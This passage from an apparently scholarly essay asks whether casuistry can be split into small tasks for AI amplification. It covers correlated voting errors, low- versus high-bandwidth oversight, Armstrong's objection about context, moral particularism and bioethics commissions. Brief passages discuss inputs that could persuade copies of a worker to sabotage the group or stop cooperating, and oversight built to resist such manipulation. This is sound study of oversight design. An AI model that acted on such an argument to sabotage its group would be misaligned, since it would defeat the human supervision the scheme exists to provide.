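Voting corrects only the errors that workers make independently. An average accuracy of 95 per cent might mean that each answer has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a risk that five votes would almost remove. But it might also mean that workers all get the same one question in twenty wrong, and then extra votes change nothing. If the describer writes "Pamela does not want treatment" and leaves out that this was her father's claim, all five workers will make the same mistake. Christiano similarly argues in *universality and security amplification* that if ten copies of him all hear the same argument for sabotaging the group, and it convinces one of them, it convinces all ten.

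The standard correction appears in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026). If any two votes have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ votes are worth

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five votes are worth about 1.7, and even a million are worth less than two. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that adding agents doesn't guarantee a more reliable majority while the correlation lasts.

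Language models often make the same mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model's 90.5. Part of that shortfall arose because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes. Even so, a majority vote of 15 models with the same average accuracy, about 75 per cent, would have been right roughly 98 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent.

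*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. This is a problem for amplification, in which every worker may be a copy of one assistant. But when Meyerson and colleagues ran the same model twice on 10,000 sample moves, the two runs had no errors in common. Errors in moving disks seem to be slips, while errors about Colombian law look more like shared misconceptions. Questions of moral relevance are probably more like the law questions, so voting is likely to help least on the twelve calls where the design depends on it most.

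### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight

The designer chooses how much a worker may read. High-bandwidth oversight gives her between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the material as she can. Low-bandwidth oversight restricts her to questions from a limited set. She can pass a longer document to other workers, but she can't read it herself.

The purpose is security, and Christiano gave rough numbers for it. He felt fairly safe assuming that none of a hundred million ($10^8$) questions would make a careful person stop cooperating, but quite unsafe assuming this of $10^{30}$ questions. In ordinary English, a message of about ten words has $10^8$ possible versions, and one of just under forty words has $10^{30}$. With only $10^8$ possible questions, the worker could in principle write down all her replies in advance, and the designers could then replace her with the list.

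A paradigm case can be compressed this way surprisingly well. "May parents refuse a safe transfusion that saves their baby?" is ten words long, and almost anyone would say no. This is roughly what makes it a paradigm, since the maxim is plain and further details are unlikely to change the verdict. Pamela's case can't be compressed this way, because a question like "May parents refuse chemotherapy that might save their daughter?" leaves out the odds, the pain and the side effects, and nobody should answer without knowing them. In a low-bandwidth scheme, workers would have to answer a great many tiny questions about her case, such as which of two chances is larger, and somebody would have to work out how those answers add up to a judgment.

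With high bandwidth, a worker can read the Illinois court's opinion beside Pamela's file. She can use the Labrenz baby as Miller's gestalt and notice whatever stands out against it, including differences nobody thought to list. But high bandwidth also increases the risk of manipulation. A moving plea from Pamela's father might be the kind of detail Tremblay wants lawyers to take in, or it might sway all five voters in the same direction.

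Christiano accepts that low bandwidth destroys some abilities. Someone who has learned French from examples can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, so a scheme in which no translator sees the whole sentence will translate worse. After enough rounds, he writes, the system may only be able to recommend a dictionary. He hopes it could compensate by learning to use outside experts safely. If practical wisdom is like fluency in French, low-bandwidth casuistry might be unable to resolve the hospital's case and only be able to recommend consulting an ethicist.

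### Giving workers the context they need

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong objected to amplification because a worker can't tell whether a task is good without knowing its full context. One of his examples is whether an AI should kill a pigeon. The answer depends a lot on whether it is a common pigeon in a city with too many of them or the last male passenger pigeon. The designers could send the full context to every worker, but this would defeat the purpose of the scheme, which was to let workers do small jobs safely while only the person at the top kept track of the overall picture. The designers could instead give each worker instructions for every trade-off she might meet, but Armstrong thinks that for any complicated task, writing those instructions would be as hard as building a safe AI.

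He was mainly worried about workers doing harm, but his objection also applies to comparing cases. It is weak against a feature check, because a worker can find out whether Pamela's doctors expected pain relief without knowing why anyone asked. It is much stronger against a question about relevance, which is the counterpart in moral reasoning to the question about the pigeon.

Armstrong objects to sending each worker a summary because summarisers can push the person at the top towards any decision through their choice of words, without lying. Pamela, for example, could truthfully be described as a girl who will die in pain within nine months if she goes untreated, or as a girl whose treatment will make her sick, make her hair fall out and probably not cure her. A supervisor could expose some of the slant by commissioning two summaries from workers who haven't seen each other's, but this wouldn't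 expose a bias that both workers share.

Workers could also ask for what they are missing. Before saying whether pain relief matters, a worker might ask how Pamela would die without treatment, and the supervisor would send the worker one more sentence. This is probably the best of the available replies, because it adds context only where a question needs it. The number of requests would also be a rough measure of how well the comparison divides. It divides fairly well if most workers stop after two or three requests, but not if they keep asking until they have the whole file. The weakness is that a worker has to suspect something is missing, and someone who has read "Pamela does not want treatment" is unlikely to ask who said so.

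The scheme could save workers' answers. Once workers have decided whether a father's report of a 12-year-old's wishes counts as her own refusal, they can reuse the verdict in the next case that raises the question. They can also save the features of the paradigms, so a new case would need ten feature checks instead of thirty. But a saved verdict on relevance may not fit the next case, just as the verdict on Ben's drunkenness didn't fit when he only wanted his coat.

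*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses guiding AI models with a store of decided cases, and concludes that nobody can fully predict how a model will extend those cases to a new one. It suggests drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on analogy to decide which principles of analogy and distinction a model should use. That might well help, but casuistry looked attractive for amplification largely because it seemed to work without anyone supplying principles.

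Two opposing advocates could spare the worker from reading the file. One argues that Pamela is like the Labrenz baby, the other argues that she is like the child in the relapse, and each points out what the other has left out. The first would bring up the pain relief, and the second the unclear bone scan. Both advocates need the whole case, but the worker sees only the point they still disagree on.

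This works well when the dispute narrows to something the worker can check. Two people who disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat can argue about an ear, then the edge of the ear, and finally a single pixel. An argument about Pamela might depend on what the bone scan showed, which a radiologist could more or less settle. But it might also depend on whether a few months with less pain are worth the sickness that the treatment causes. The worker would then face the relevance question again, with the best paragraph from each side's advocate but still no simple way to check the answer.

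## Philosophical arguments about relevant similarity

The simplest question to ask a worker about two cases is how similar they are. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought this question had no answer. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack", and one of his arguments was a short piece of arithmetic.

Suppose the universe contains $n$ things, and any class of things counts as a property that its members share. A class that includes both Pamela Hamilton's case and the Labrenz transfusion can include or leave out each of the other $n-2$ things, so the two cases share $2^{n-2}$ properties. The number is the same for any other pair, so by this count Pamela's case shares as many properties with a parking ticket as with the transfusion.

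Any two cases share endlessly many properties, most of them absurd. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, points out that the people in any two cases are alike in not being one fish, in not being two fish, and so on. Goodman argued that counting only important properties does not solve the problem, because importance changes with the context and with who is making the comparison. At an airport, a pilot cares about the weight of the bags, while a passenger cares about where they are going and who owns them. Similarly, suppose that two glasses hold clear liquid and a third holds red. The clear ones look most alike, but if one of them contains hydrochloric acid and the red liquid is dyed water, a thirsty person will group the glasses differently.

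Once somebody has named the property that matters, the word "similar" adds nothing. Two bags that are similar in weight weigh about the same. A supervisor therefore has to ask about something more specific than similarity, which may take only a few extra words. A baggage handler who knows that weight is the relevant property can sort bags without learning anything else about the flight. But a worker who knows that the question is whether parents may refuse treatment still doesn't know which facts about Pamela to compare.

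### Holism and the stolen book

Even a good list of relevant features may not be enough, because a feature that counts in one case may not count in another. In Jonathan Dancy's best-known example, you borrow a book from a friend and then learn that she stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender. Dancy claims that in this case it is no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by the library's right to the book. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* also concludes that it would be wrong to return the item to the thief.

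The holism of reasons is the claim that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. Dancy gives examples of complete reversal. The pleasure an act would give you is usually a reason to do it, but when a child squashes worms for fun, the child's pleasure makes the act worse.

Particularism is more radical than it may sound. Chappell (2005), in *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's book of that name, complains that many writers confuse it with the advice to pay attention to details or to avoid deciding mechanically, which almost anyone could accept. The early twentieth-century philosopher W. D. Ross already thought that no exceptionless principle could settle what a person ought to do overall. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he accepted principles about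 which considerations count, such as that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. Dancy doubts even these "contributory" principles.

If Ross is right, workers can tell a supervisor whether each feature counts for or against an act, and only the final weighing is hard. If Dancy is right, a worker who sees only one feature may not know whether it counts for or against.

Suppose Ana discovers that Ben stole the car he lent her. Workers compare this case with the paradigm, an ordinary request to return a borrowed car. They correctly report that in both cases Ana borrowed the car from Ben, she said she would return it, and he wants it now. But a supervisor who counted these matches would have Ana hand the car to a thief. A shared feature supports the paradigm's verdict only if it counts in the same way in both cases.

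A defender of principles could reply that the workers identified the wrong feature. Perhaps "borrowed" doesn't always count, but "borrowed from the rightful owner" does. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) similarly objects that Dancy's examples concern reasons that aren't ultimate. Borrowing matters because of something deeper, such as ownership, and that reason might count the same way in every case. Crisp also thinks it is hard to deny that some reasons never vary, such as the fact that an act causes suffering to a non-rational being.

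Pamela's pain relief seems fairly stable in this sense, since it favoured treatment however anyone described her case. But an isolated worker would still have missed how much it mattered. So even if Crisp is right about some reasons, workers who know which way each reason points may still be unable to say how strong that reason is.

### Three claims that go by the name of holism

People who appeal to holism may mean that features interact, that the list of possible interactions never ends, or that nobody can put the resulting judgment into words. These claims have different consequences for dividing moral reasoning into small tasks, and the example of the stolen book supports only the first.

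If the only difficulty is that features of a case interact, the reasoning can still be divided into small tasks, but there are more questions to answer. One worker can find out whether you borrowed a book and another whether the lender stole it, and neither answer depends on what the other worker reports. The rule for combining the answers can then treat borrowing as a reason to return the book unless the lender stole it. That rule can't just add up the features one by one. Working out the interactions could take a lot of work, since ten yes-or-no features make 45 pairs that might interact and 1,024 possible combinations, but presumably most of them don't interact in any way that matters.

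A more serious problem is that the list of questions may be endless. After a question about theft, the supervisor might add one about whether the lender is drunk, then one about whether he only wants his coat, and never be sure that she had finished. *The Contextual Nature of Cognition and Dancy's Moral Particularism* (Lovas, 2007) quotes David McNaughton and Piers Rawling, who disagree. They maintain that a principle can depend on unstated conditions, but that the list of them "is not open-ended, and it is knowable in advance". If they are right, the supervisor could write all her questions once and use them for every case.

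A finite list may still be too long to use. Guarini calls a principle "surveyable" if a person can consciously reason with it. A principle that filled a thousand encyclopaedia volumes wouldn't qualify, and he suspects that even a single volume would be too much. Computers can handle longer principles. He estimates that a thousand volumes would hold about 200 million lines of code, roughly the size of one version of the Debian operating system. Many workers could together apply a list that long, although no person could check that it was right.

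In Cullity and Holton (2002), *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Richard Holton handles the endless list of possible exceptions to a moral principle by adding a premise to each moral argument that amounts to "and that's it". For example, you borrowed a book, your friend wants it back, and that's it, so you ought to return it. If it turns out that she stole the book, the principle still holds, because the premise "that's it" was false. Holton concludes that there can be true moral principles even if no finite set of them covers all of ethics.

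This lets a supervisor replace the endless list with one extra question, "Is there anything else here that matters?" Separate workers can deal with everything before it, but this question seems to need someone who has read the whole file. The supervisor could try splitting it by giving each worker one page and asking for anything unusual. That would probably catch a library stamp inside the cover of the book, but it would be much less likely to catch two ordinary facts on different pages that matter only together.

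If the judgment can't be put into words at all, it can't be divided into written questions, because nobody could write the subquestions and a worker who noticed something important couldn't report it. But examples like Dancy's can't show that the judgment is impossible to put into words. The stolen book example persuades people because one sentence is enough to say what makes the difference. A good judge may be unable to explain her own judgments, just as native speakers of English often can't state the rules of its grammar, but linguists can state many of those rules. Evidence that the judgment can't be put into words would have to come from cases in which good judges agree and nobody can say why, even after careful study.

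### Horty's default rules

If holism means only that features interact, ordinary general rules can represent it. The philosopher and logician John Horty argued for this in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). A default rule supports a conclusion unless something blocks it. For the stolen book, three rules are enough:

$$
\begin{aligned}
d_1 &: \text{borrowed} \rightarrow \text{return it to the lender}\\
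d_2 &: \text{stolen by the lender} \rightarrow \text{set } d_1 \text{ aside}\\
d_3 &: \text{stolen by the lender} \rightarrow \text{return it to the owner}
\end{aligned}
$$

On Horty's account, a fact is a reason when it triggers a rule that nothing has set aside. If all you know is that you borrowed the book, $d_1$ applies, and the borrowing is a reason to return it to your friend. When you learn about the theft, $d_2$ removes $d_1$ from consideration. The borrowing is then no reason at all, as Dancy claims, and under $d_3$ you should take the book to the library. The rules are general and stay the same throughout, so holism doesn't show that moral reasoning can do without principles.

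This suggests that the work can be divided. One worker can check whether you borrowed the book, another can check whether the lender stole it, and a program can apply the rules. Horty later built related models of legal precedent, in which past decisions determine the priorities among reasons.

But somebody has to write $d_2$, and if nobody has thought of theft, the program will return the book to the thief without flagging a problem. A particularist could fairly say that the rules only record a moral judgment someone has already made by looking at a whole case. Horty answers the claim that interaction rules out principles, but his argument doesn't settle whether anyone could write down enough of them in advance.

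### Analogy as an unstated rule

It isn't obvious what kind of argument a casuist is making when she argues from the Labrenz baby's case to Pamela's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that a further similarity exists. Philosophers disagree about what makes the accepted similarities support the conclusion. One answer is that every good analogy depends on an unstated general rule.

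The legal scholar Scott Brewer gave a detailed account of how lawyers reason from settled cases in "Exemplary Reasoning" (1996). A lawyer looks at the settled case and proposes a rule that would explain it. She then checks the rule against other cases and against the reasons that might justify it, revising it where necessary. Finally, she applies it to the new case by ordinary deduction.

This reasoning divides very well into small tasks. Suppose one worker reads the Labrenz decision and proposes the rule "Parents may not refuse treatment that will probably save their child's life." Any number of other workers can test the rule, and each needs only the rule and one settled case. If any settled case contradicts the rule, the supervisor sends it back. The last worker applies the surviving rule to Pamela's case.

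Pamela's chance of long-term remission was at best 50 per cent, so the treatment would not "probably" save her life, and the rule does not settle her case. The worker could have proposed "a substantial chance of saving" instead, but then somebody would have to decide whether 25 per cent is substantial. The worker could also have proposed "Parents may not refuse a safe treatment that saves their child", which fits the transfusion just as well but does not cover chemotherapy.

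Goodman had a similar worry about prediction. Any set of points on a graph lies on countless curves, so wherever the next point falls, it will continue some pattern in the earlier ones. Judges face the same difficulty when several rules fit the precedents equally well. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, they then choose between the rules by considering things like justice and policy. A worker who had to choose a rule for Pamela's case would need to do the same, and she probably could not do it well without knowing quite a lot about children like Pamela.

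Similar cases may also share no single feature that a rule could mention. Goodman describes three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair has a colour in common, but no colour appears on all three. A worker who groups three paradigms because every two of them are alike could likewise end up with a group that has no feature common to all three.

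Making the rule explicit also seems to make the analogy unnecessary, as the philosopher Monroe Beardsley recognised. If parents may never refuse treatment that offers a substantial chance of life, the verdict on Pamela follows without any mention of the Labrenz baby, though that case may have helped someone think of the rule. On this reading, casuistry needs principles, and the particularist can attack each principle with a new exception.

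People also argue from cases when they disagree about the rule itself. In the 1970s, American law did not treat forced sex within marriage as rape. Reformers compared it with assaults that everyone already called rape, and their opponents replied with supposed differences, for example that a wife had consented by marrying or that the psychological harm was smaller. The reformers answered the first point by appealing to equality, and the second with studies that found the opposite. They could hardly have started from the premise that all forced sex is rape, because that was what they were trying to establish.

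The philosopher Trudy Govier thinks that such arguments imply some general claim, but that people can evaluate them without knowing exactly what it is, and often do not know. In *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument*, she senses some consensus that analogies of this kind are different from deductions. Guarini (2004) also rejects the deductive reading. One reason to reject it is that analogies can be stronger or weaker, whereas a deduction is either valid or not. A defender of rules can answer that the uncertainty is about whether the rule is true, and this answer is quite plausible in Pamela's case.

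### Analogy as trained perception

Lloyd Weinreb, a Harvard law professor, defended the opposite view in *Legal Reason* (2005). He thought that lawyers see likenesses much as everyone else does, and that experience and legal training teach them which ones matter. One of his main examples is an 1896 New York case about a passenger whose money was stolen from his steamboat cabin. Innkeepers had to compensate guests for such thefts even if they had not been careless, while railway companies with sleeping cars had to compensate passengers only if they had been careless. The judges decided that the steamboat was like an inn and gave reasons, but Weinreb thought they did not need a rule that settled the matter beforehand.

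This view avoids the particularist objection because it doesn't rely on a principle that an exception could defeat. It also fits what casuists report about their own work, including Miller's comparison of a paradigm to a gestalt. But it makes the judgment hard to divide. If a judge recognises the likeness by considering the privacy of the cabin, the price of the ticket and the opportunities for theft together, workers who each see only one of these may be unable to recognise it.

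A judgment that is hard to divide can still be a small task. The steamboat case fits into a paragraph, and a supervisor could show it to fifty experienced lawyers and count their votes. Pamela's case is much longer, and shortening it would raise Armstrong's problem with summaries again.

Weinreb's account also makes the answers hard to check, which is a serious drawback in a scheme meant to let people supervise each step. If the account is right and two well-trained lawyers see different likenesses, a supervisor can do little except consult a third lawyer or ask the two to look again. The lawyers can offer reasons, but if those reasons didn't produce the judgment, refuting one may not change anyone's mind.

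### Guarini on degrees of similarity

Dancy needed to explain how people could learn right from wrong without principles, and he suggested that artificial neural networks might provide an explanation. Such a network can learn from examples to classify new ones without being given a rule. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, tested the idea with a small network that received descriptions of cases phrase by phrase and had to classify each case as permissible or impermissible. In every case, Jack or Jill either killed the other or allowed the other to die, and the description usually included a motive or a consequence.

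Guarini designed some of the cases to resemble an argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her example, you wake up in hospital after a society of music lovers has kidnapped you and connected you to a sick violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Most people think you may disconnect yourself. Thomson compared this with pregnancy after rape, where force has also made one life depend on another. Some people who had thought abortion wrong in such cases changed their minds when they saw the similarity.

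The network learned to classify allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same reason as impermissible. In one case, Jill killed Jack to escape an imposed burden, nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, but Guarini found that its internal representation of the case was closer to those of the permissible cases than to those of the impermissible ones. The burden and the loss of privacy seemed to count in Jill's favour, even though the killing outweighed them. He suggests that someone whose judgments had this structure might be especially open to changing her mind.

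So a system that had learned without explicit rules seemed to contain something like contributory principles. This supports the argument that Guarini had made against Dancy in 2010. Moral comparisons come in degrees. Guarini (2016) writes in *Two-wise and Three-wise Similarity, and Non-deductive Analogical Arguments* that one case can be more similar to a second than to a third. To make sense of this, we seem to need dimensions along which cases can be near or far apart, and contributory principles are attempts to state those dimensions.

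Guarini uses the example of killing. Two killings may be morally similar even if only one victim was blameless or only one of the killings was permissible. If the fact of killing explains judgments of similarity across a wide range of cases, it probably makes a regular contribution to them. Blamelessness might then be what Dancy himself calls an intensifier, a feature that strengthens another reason. Dancy, who denies that reasons have to contribute in a regular way, has to explain differences of degree some other way.

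A particularist can accept that similarity comes in degrees and say that the dimensions change with the case, as they did for Goodman's thirsty person. People can often tell that a child looks more like her mother than her father without applying one list of features to every family. Dancy also allows for "default" reasons, which count unless something switches them off, and these could explain much of the regularity. Guarini himself calls the network a "crude, simplistic, toy-like approximation". It is weak evidence because its cases used few motives and consequences, which made stable contributions easy to learn.

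The particularist's answers keep her view defensible, but they leave the casuist with a practical problem. Jonsen's method orders cases by their distance from a paradigm, and if the relevant dimensions might change at every step, it is unclear what keeps the order stable. Some regularity seems necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a cautious version of particularism that would allow this, since it accepts that there may be some moral principles. Even partial regularity would help a supervisor. If killing, pain and broken promises nearly always count in the same direction, she can save those answers and read the whole file only for the exceptions.

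### Analogy as a demand for consistency

A past verdict might also constrain a new one without a rule or a special kind of perception. Grant Lamond's "Do Precedents Create Rules?" (2005) defends such a view about law. On his account, later judges have to treat a precedent as correctly decided on its own facts. They can reach a different result in a new case only if some difference between the cases justifies it. The judge has to say why the new case does or doesn't deserve the same treatment, but not what should happen in every similar case.

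Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar developed an account of moral consistency reasoning, which Paulo (2019) examines in detail in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*. Their main example is Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed, snow-blind, at a family's door while the Nazis were hunting him. The mother very reluctantly decided to hand him over, because the Nazis would murder her family if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one on the run. She was horrified at the thought of anyone surrendering Marius and could find no morally relevant difference between him and Jan, so she changed her mind.

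Campbell and Kumar call her two judgments practically inconsistent, meaning they would have led to incompatible actions if the two cases had been the same case. The judgments didn't contradict each other, though, because they were about different people.

They divide this reasoning into five steps, which Paulo illustrates with Peter Singer's argument about famine. First, a person responds quickly to two cases. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a pond, even if it ruins a new suit, but that they may buy luxuries with money that could have fed a starving child abroad. Second, the person notices that the cases seem alike and looks for a difference, such as distance. Third, if distance doesn't seem to matter, she feels uncomfortable and wants to resolve the conflict. Fourth, she can revise whichever response seems weaker or propose another difference. Fifth, if she proposes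 a difference, she builds it into a new case and starts again. For example, someone might object that other people could also feed the starving child. Singer put other people around the pond, all doing nothing, and argued that you must still save the drowning child.

Several of these steps would suit separate workers. To test whether a difference matters, the supervisor can ask for verdicts on two short cases that are identical except for that difference. One worker judges the case of a child whose chemotherapy would relieve her pain, another judges the same case except that the chemotherapy would not relieve it, and the supervisor compares the answers. This method is probably the philosophical literature's most useful contribution to the design for Pamela's case, because it replaces an abstract question about relevance with two concrete ones.

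Such a test is limited because a feature's effect can depend on the other features of the case. Other people around a pond may make no difference to your duty, while a billion other possible donors do make a difference in a famine. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), Shelly Kagan warned against inferring from one carefully matched pair that a feature has the same effect everywhere. The supervisor can run the test against several backgrounds, but somebody has to know Pamela's case to judge whether a background is close enough to it.

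Dividing the work would also remove the discomfort that prompts people to reconsider. The mother felt it because she had made both judgments herself. If one worker had judged Jan and another Marius, neither would have noticed anything wrong. A program could flag the conflict and discard the less confident verdict, provided someone had told it the cases were relevantly similar. But checking every pair soon becomes laborious, since a hundred settled cases make 4,950 pairs. Guarini thinks people can manage coherence only locally, among the few cases they have in mind at a time.

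Consistency also leaves a great deal undecided. The mother could have made her views consistent by deciding that the family in Oslo should surrender Marius too. Paulo adds that moral problems usually arrive one at a time, so someone has to think of a case to compare them with, and that the method is more useful for finding which beliefs are inconsistent than for finding which are right. It does little to help Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French, because he had good reasons for both and no inconsistency to remove.

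Cass Sunstein's account of legal analogy falls between the demand for consistency and the search for a rule. He thinks an analogy needs some principle to connect the cases, but the principle can be modest, and people can accept it while disagreeing completely about the theory behind it. He calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. Jonsen and Toulmin had noticed something similar on the commission where they worked, whose members agreed about particular cases far more readily than about their reasons.

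A supervisor could count workers' verdicts and ignore their theories. One worker might order the Labrenz transfusion because life is sacred, and another because the treatment is safe and the benefit enormous, and their agreement would be enough to make the case a paradigm. But the same two workers could easily disagree about Pamela, whose treatment is neither safe nor likely to cure her. Agreement on easy cases is therefore a poor guide to agreement on hard ones, and a supervisor who discards the workers' reasons would lose the best way to predict which cases they will disagree about.

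Paulo's own proposal, Consistency Reasoning Casuistry, keeps the reasons and borrows its structure from the common law. Someone describes the case, states the moral question, reasons about it, and reaches a tentative rule that determines the verdict. Later reasoners start from that rule, although they may distinguish a new case from the old one. They can reason about the question by comparing cases for consistency, drawing analogies, or applying rules directly. The method brings back principles, but they are narrow and people revise them as cases accumulate, so a particularist's exception leads to an amendment and doesn't defeat the whole method.

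In this form, casuistry could supply many of the short rules workers need. Describing the case remains the hardest part to delegate. Paulo quotes Frances Kamm, a philosopher famous for her intricate hypothetical cases, as saying that to judge a case "you have to sink into these details". He suggests moral education, personal experience and novels as ways to develop the necessary imagination. A worker with a few minutes and one paragraph would need to have developed it already.

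## Choosing and describing cases in bioethics practice

Since the 1970s, bioethicists have had to describe real cases, find paradigms for them and agree on a verdict, often in committees whose members held very different religious and philosophical views. Their experience is the best record of casuistry in use, although hardly anyone designed this work as an experiment.

### The National Commission

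Jonsen and Toulmin encountered casuistry at the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which worked from 1974 to 1978. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the others included lawyers and theologians. The members had to say when researchers could experiment on people such as young children and prisoners. Toulmin (1982) recalls in *Equity and Principles* that many onlookers expected a confusion of rival opinions, and that one joked that the members would decide matters of eternal principle by six votes to five.

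They came close to agreement on almost everything, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it in detail with easier ones. For instance, they agreed about the consent procedures that researchers needed for five-year-olds. They began to disagree when they asked which principles justified their recommendations, with the Catholics citing Catholic principles and the humanists citing humanist ones.

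Toulmin inferred that the verdicts did not rest on the principles, because the members were surer about the five-year-olds than about any principle that was supposed to support their judgment. He came to suspect that people cite principles mainly to connect their moral judgments with their other beliefs.

But the Commission also produced a famous set of principles. Congress had told it to identify the basic principles of research ethics, as Beauchamp points out, and its *Belmont Report* named three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In an oral history from the US Department of Health and Human Services, a participant recalls that planning for this work began fairly early and that the members spent a four-day retreat on it about halfway through, so the principles were not an afterthought. The National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse* describes the Commission's recommendations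 as based on them, and First Things' *A Matter of Principles?* treats the Commission as perhaps the first influential user of the principles approach that Toulmin attacked.

Beauchamp wrote the drafts of the *Belmont Report*, and his 2004 interview with HHS, *Tom Beauchamp*, gives some support to both sides. He remembers complete agreement that the three principles should structure the Commission's thinking. But when he asked the staff director what the principles meant, the director said he wasn't sure and doubted that the Commission was either. The members spent relatively little meeting time on the report, and Beauchamp repeatedly checked his drafts against the Commission's other reports to remove inconsistencies. This sounds more like fitting principles to verdicts than deriving verdicts from them. Toulmin himself spent a day with Beauchamp and Jonsen going through every word of the final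 text.

The two accounts are compatible, because eleven people could agree on three very broad headings and use them to notice what mattered in a case while disagreeing about why the headings were right. Gaffney questioned instead why Jonsen and Toulmin called the procedure casuistry, since the cases seemed to come first and the principles only afterwards.

An obvious paradigm case is the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors watched Black men with syphilis for forty years without treating them. Beauchamp remembers it as "a big red flag" that everyone knew was there, but he doesn't think it helped the Commission decide much about fetuses, children or prisoners. Perhaps it helped little because it was so plainly wrong that most proposals the Commission had to consider would have been very different from it.

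The kind of agreement the members reached is also unclear. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, reads Toulmin's story as an example of overlapping consensus, the philosopher John Rawls's term for people reaching the same conclusion from different premises. In a compromise, people endorse a position for the group's sake while privately holding another. For example, a British committee under Mary Warnock gave each side part of what it wanted by recommending that research on human embryos be allowed for up to 14 days after fertilisation. An outsider can't easily tell the two kinds of agreement apart. Commissions also have a strong reason to compromise because, as the chairman of a later US commission admitted, a body that can only persuade has little effect unless it is nearly unanimous.

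Some committees fail to agree even when they have a close comparison. Benjamin describes a hospital committee that was writing a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses. Other adult Witnesses could refuse a lifesaving transfusion, and the committee had to decide whether pregnant Witnesses could too. Members disagreed about whether pregnancy made the cases different. Some thought it didn't change a woman's right to control her body, while some doctors regarded the fetus as a second patient. After two years and many changes of mind, the committee gave up on a policy and described the competing principles instead.

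The National Commission had no comparison group that argued from principles. Its members may have agreed because they compared cases, because they had worked together for years, or because the people who appointed them had chosen reasonable colleagues. Toulmin's account suggests that people can agree about cases without agreeing on a theory. It does not suggest that they could do so if the reasoning were divided into separate parts, because the members discussed each class of cases together.

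### Deciding what a case is about

Before comparing a case with a paradigm, someone has to identify what kind of case it is. Arras, in *Principles and Particularity*, calls this skill "moral diagnosis". Removing a feeding tube, for example, might be described as an intentional killing or as the merciful end of a treatment that has stopped working. The choice of description largely determines which paradigm is used.

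At the New York hospital where Arras worked, intensive care staff were arguing about a family's request to wind down treatment. Some favoured a gradual withdrawal, and others objected that the unit existed to provide aggressive care. His colleague Nancy Dubler suggested that the case was really about how to offer hospice care inside an intensive care unit, and both sides welcomed this as a way to resolve the dispute. Arras thinks such suggestions come from experience and imagination rather than from a rule. A worker who had heard only one side would have been unlikely to think of Dubler's suggestion.

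Arras's longest example is a man with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis in a public hospital in the Bronx. Arras first describes him in one paragraph, which was about the usual length in the bioethics literature. The man injects drugs and insists on leaving his room to wander the corridors and lobby, where he could infect others with a potentially lethal disease. The ethical question is whether the staff may lock him in.

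Arras then gives a much longer description. The room was very cold. Staff had promised the man a television and a telephone, and when neither arrived he went looking for them. Nurses took away his clothes to stop him leaving, and blankets were scarce. When he went out again, a doctor had a guard handcuff him to the bed by his hands and feet. The doctor in charge of his care was pregnant and afraid of infection, and the hospital had not supplied effective masks, so she had never seen or spoken to him. He refused painful injections of one drug into his muscles but accepted the same drug through a vein.

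Someone who knew only the short version might compare him with a carrier who knowingly exposes strangers, while someone who knew the longer one might think of a patient whom a hospital has abused. He could infect people in both versions, so the extra detail doesn't obviously settle whether the staff may detain him. It does add another option, which is to give him a blanket and a telephone first.

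Even a summary of the longer description can mislead. Arras comments that the man began to cooperate once he had a better room and something to do. But the description also reports that after four weeks of treatment he talked about leaving the hospital and began pulling out his drips. A worker given only Arras's comment would picture a more reasonable patient than would a worker who read the whole description.

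In the design for Pamela's case, separate workers check a list of features. If they did this for the man in the Bronx, their answers could all be accurate and still be badly misleading. He did leave his room, he did refuse medication, and he was a danger to others. But nobody would mention the cold unless whoever wrote the list had thought of it.

Doctors and nurses usually describe the case. Arras wants social workers to contribute too, and the ethicist to help construct the case instead of accepting the professionals' account. Miller, in *Narrative and Casuistry*, replies that the additional contributors may have to adopt the doctors' vocabulary to be heard. When the contributors' interests conflict, somebody still has to decide whose should prevail. A supervisor who commissioned one summary from a nurse and another from a social worker would have the same problem.

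### Bias and the need for a shared outlook

The philosopher Loretta Kopelman argued in 1994 that bias can enter when casuists describe a case, frame it, select a paradigm or compare the two. To pick out the relevant features, casuists need general views about what is relevant, and some of those views may be prejudiced or one-sided. Comparing more carefully may not help, because the comparison relies on the same views.

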